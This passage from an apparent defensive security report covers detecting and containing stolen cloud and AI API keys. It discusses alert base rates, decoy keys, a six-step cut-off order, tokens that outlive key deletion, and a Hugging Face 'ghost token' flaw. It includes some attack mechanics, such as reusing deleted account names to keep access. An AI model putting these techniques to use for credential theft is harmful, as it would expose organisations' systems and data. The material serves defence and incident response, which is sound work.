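Research accounts are much harder to watch than the website's key. A data scientist may try three new models in a week, move a job to another region because it has spare processors, and send a hundred times the usual number of requests before a deadline. If the company sets its alarm low, each of these will trigger an alert and staff will learn to ignore the alerts. If it sets the alarm above the largest experiment, a thief can use that much without setting it off. METR's thief went unnoticed for three weeks amid traffic of this kind.

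It is better to give each experiment its own identity, with a planned start, end and budget, because any use after the end date is then suspicious, however small. Elastic suggests filtering out routine alerts based on the machine's role and the program that started a process. It suggests keeping alerts for serious outcomes, such as a program collecting credentials, even when that program is an approved AI agent.

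Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and the connections among them revealed a break-in. It then used other models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models would not process the attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, even at weekends.

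### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when theft is rare. In a hypothetical year, the delivery company has grown to 200 machine identities, and its software checks each one once a day, for a total of 73,000 checks. A thief is active during 10 of those checks. The software raises an alarm in 90% of those 10 and, by mistake, in 1% of the rest, which gives 9 real alarms and about 730 false ones.

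Over the year it produces 9 real alerts and about 730 false ones. If *p* is the share of checks in which a thief is active, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here 1.2% of alerts, or one in 82, would involve a thief. Staff would have to investigate two alerts a day and would find a thief about once every six weeks.

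The company could require two signals, such as an unfamiliar model and a jump in volume. If both had the same error rates and were independent, there would be about 8 real alerts and 7 false ones. But a new research project often triggers both at once. If the second signal also appeared in 20% of the first one's false alarms, 146 false alerts would remain and about 5% of all alerts would be real. Signals with separate innocent causes, such as a new address and a request to list permissions, would probably make a better pair.

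### Decoy keys

A decoy key, also called a honeytoken or canary, is a key with no useful permissions that a company puts where an intruder might look. The company gets an alert whenever anyone tries to use it. No legitimate program needs the key, so there is hardly any normal use to confuse with theft.

*Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) recommends AWS keys as decoys because attackers want them, defenders can easily make them safe, and real ones turn up in so many places that a decoy looks natural. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool from the security company Tracebit that puts decoy AWS credentials into GitHub build jobs. Malware like that in LiteLLM would probably take the decoy too, but a thief who went straight to the metadata service for a token would not touch it.

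Decoys also show how fast thieves work. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes an experiment that put live AWS keys in 75 private code repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours. The first visitor arrived after six minutes. The experiment's author, who posts as peternovakdev, added that most first contacts came at around eight minutes, and that the busiest visitor only asked AWS whose keys they were.

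Others have measured shorter times. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites a test by Cybenari in which someone found and used a key on GitHub within 127 seconds. longform.social reports only six cases, in which thieves tested AWS keys 30 to 105 seconds after taking them from decoy AI servers. Those times are measured from the theft, not from when the key became visible. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a similar experiment in which the first attempts to use working keys with access to AI models also came within minutes.

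Some people who try an exposed key are not criminals. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy AWS keys on GitHub and got so many alerts that he or she turned them off. Nearly all the attempts came from one company. A decoy in a private place, such as the settings of the delivery company's notebook server, should produce far fewer alerts, and those alerts should be more likely to indicate a real attack.

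### Cutting off the identity, in order

Suppose the company learns on a Saturday that somebody has copied the build server's key file. Its response has six steps:

1. Copy the logs to an account that the stolen identity can't change.
2. Disable the stolen key.
3. Block tokens that the thief has already obtained with it.
4. Remove any accounts and keys that the thief has added.
5. Replace every secret that the identity could read.
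6. Check the models and data that it could change.

Saving the logs comes first because an intruder may delete them, but it shouldn't delay the other steps. If charges are rising, one person can copy the logs while another disables the key. Disabling the key is safer than deleting it at this stage, because the company can re-enable it if a legitimate program stops working. Shutting down the server where the key leaked does not disable the key. In the longform.social experiment, attempts to use the stolen keys continued for at least 17 hours after the decoy servers were gone.

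The company has to remove any access the thief added before it replaces its secrets, or the thief may read the new ones. Google Cloud tells investigators to look for new service-account keys, new users and new keys for logging in to machines. Expel's *GCP Incident report* describes an intruder in 2022 who obtained a service account's credentials and tried to create another key for it. The company also has to fix the weakness that let the thief in.

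Replacing a secret means making a new one, giving it to every program that needs it and cancelling the old one, but people often skip the last step. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* examined more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket and found that most attempted fixes overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history, none of which cancels a key. Website owners also removed keys from their pages more often than they cancelled them.

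Finally, the delivery company would check its models against their recorded hashes and its training data against a saved version, then retrain any model that had used altered records. After its intrusion, Hugging Face went further by rebuilding the compromised machines, checking its container images and published packages, and beginning to replace secrets beyond those it knew were stolen.

### Why deleting a key may not end access

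A program uses its key file to obtain short-lived access tokens, then presents those tokens with its requests. Deleting a stolen key prevents the thief from getting more tokens, but those already issued keep working until they expire. According to Google Cloud, a service account's access token can't be revoked. It lasts up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has allowed longer lifetimes. Google Cloud also warns that copied tokens work elsewhere, so removing the thief from the compromised machine doesn't stop them from using the tokens.

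The company therefore has to act on the account itself. It can disable the account, which immediately cuts off every program that uses it, or apply a deny policy, which blocks sensitive actions but leaves the account in place for investigators. Google tells customers to wait until the last stolen token has expired before lifting either measure. An administrator who re-enabled the account after 20 minutes to get the build server working could let the thief back in.

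A key's cancellation can take time to reach all of a provider's servers. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, created and deleted keys in ten trials while sending three to five requests a second. The deleted keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

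| What the owner cancels | How long it may keep working |
|---|---|
| Older Google API key | Up to about 23 minutes in Leon's trials |
| Newer Gemini key | About 1 minute |
| Google service-account key | About 5 seconds |
| Token already issued to a service account | Until it expires, unless the owner blocks the account |

A thief running up $9,300 an hour, as the Polish taxi company's did, could add at most about $3,600 in 23 minutes. Google told owners in its console that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Google first closed Leon's report as something it would not fix, then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Google's faster handling of its other keys supports Leon's view that the delay is avoidable. Leon advises owners to allow 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and to watch the key's usage during that time.

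Leon cites earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that a deleted AWS key kept working for four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. The company should therefore check again for added keys after the cancellation has taken effect.

### Tokens that survive a change of owner

Gu and colleagues found a flaw at Hugging Face that left a token valid after the account it came from was deleted. Hugging Face issued a signed token, valid for 24 hours, to let someone open a private app. The token was stateless, meaning that the site could check it without looking up whether the app still had the same owner. Hugging Face also let people reuse the names of deleted accounts.

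An attacker could guess a name that an organisation was likely to want, register it and create a private app under it. The attacker would then request a token for the app and delete the app and the account. If the real organisation later registered the name and created an app with the same name, the old token would give the attacker access to the new app, even if it was private. Gu and colleagues call such a token a ghost token.

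The attacker had to guess both the account name and the app name. The account name was often easy to predict, because 51% of the 8,462 organisations with apps on Hugging Face had the same name as an organisation on GitHub. App names were harder to guess, because only 4.9% of the matching organisations' apps had the same name as one of the organisation's GitHub repositories. Timing was another obstacle, because the attacker had to keep registering and deleting the account to get fresh tokens, and could get no more this way once the real organisation had the name. The last token would expire within a day. The flaw therefore seems better suited to attacking one chosen organisation than to mass theft, though a day is plenty of time to copy a private app's data.

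Gu and colleagues reported the flaw to Hugging Face, but they don't say whether it was one of the flaws the company fixed. When they wrote to the owners of vulnerable apps, they did not mention the platform's authorisation flaws, which include ghost tokens, because those had not yet been fixed.

They recommend that platforms build a way to revoke such tokens and restrict the reuse of important names. A platform could also put a permanent ID number in each token, like the one PyPI uses to check GitHub owners, so that a new app with an old name would not match. Revocation makes stateless tokens less convenient because the site has to check a list of cancelled ones, but this seems worthwhile for access to private apps.

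### Should providers disable leaked keys automatically?

If thieves try an exposed key within minutes, an email to its owner will often arrive too late. Engineers can also be reluctant to replace a key that is in use, because they have to change it in two places at once, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Leaked Access Keys*.

Since 16 June 2024, Google has by default disabled service-account keys that it detects in public code. Liu and Martucci (2024), in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*, acknowledge that this could interrupt customers' live systems, so Google lets customers opt out. Google emails customers who opt out about the leak but leaves the key working unless someone uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud.

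Two years later, such keys were still the largest group of working credentials that Truffle Security found in public code. Some owners may have opted out, and Google may have missed some keys. Google's announcement also promised to disable only newly detected keys. A company that finds its own key in public should cancel it without waiting for Google.

Google's default is right for most keys, because an outage is obvious and usually brief, whereas a theft can go unnoticed for weeks. But the harm from an outage depends on what the key is used for. If Google disabled the build server's key, the delivery company couldn't upload new models until Monday, but customers wouldn't notice. Disabling the key could also stop the website if one account ran the whole pipeline. Separate identities therefore make automatic disabling much easier to accept.

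The company can apply the same reasoning to its own alarms. When someone uses a decoy, software could immediately disable the real credentials stored beside it, because a false alarm is unlikely. Unusual volume is too weak a reason to disable an account automatically. In the example with 200 identities, doing so at every alert would interrupt legitimate work about 81 times for each real theft, so a person should check each alert first.
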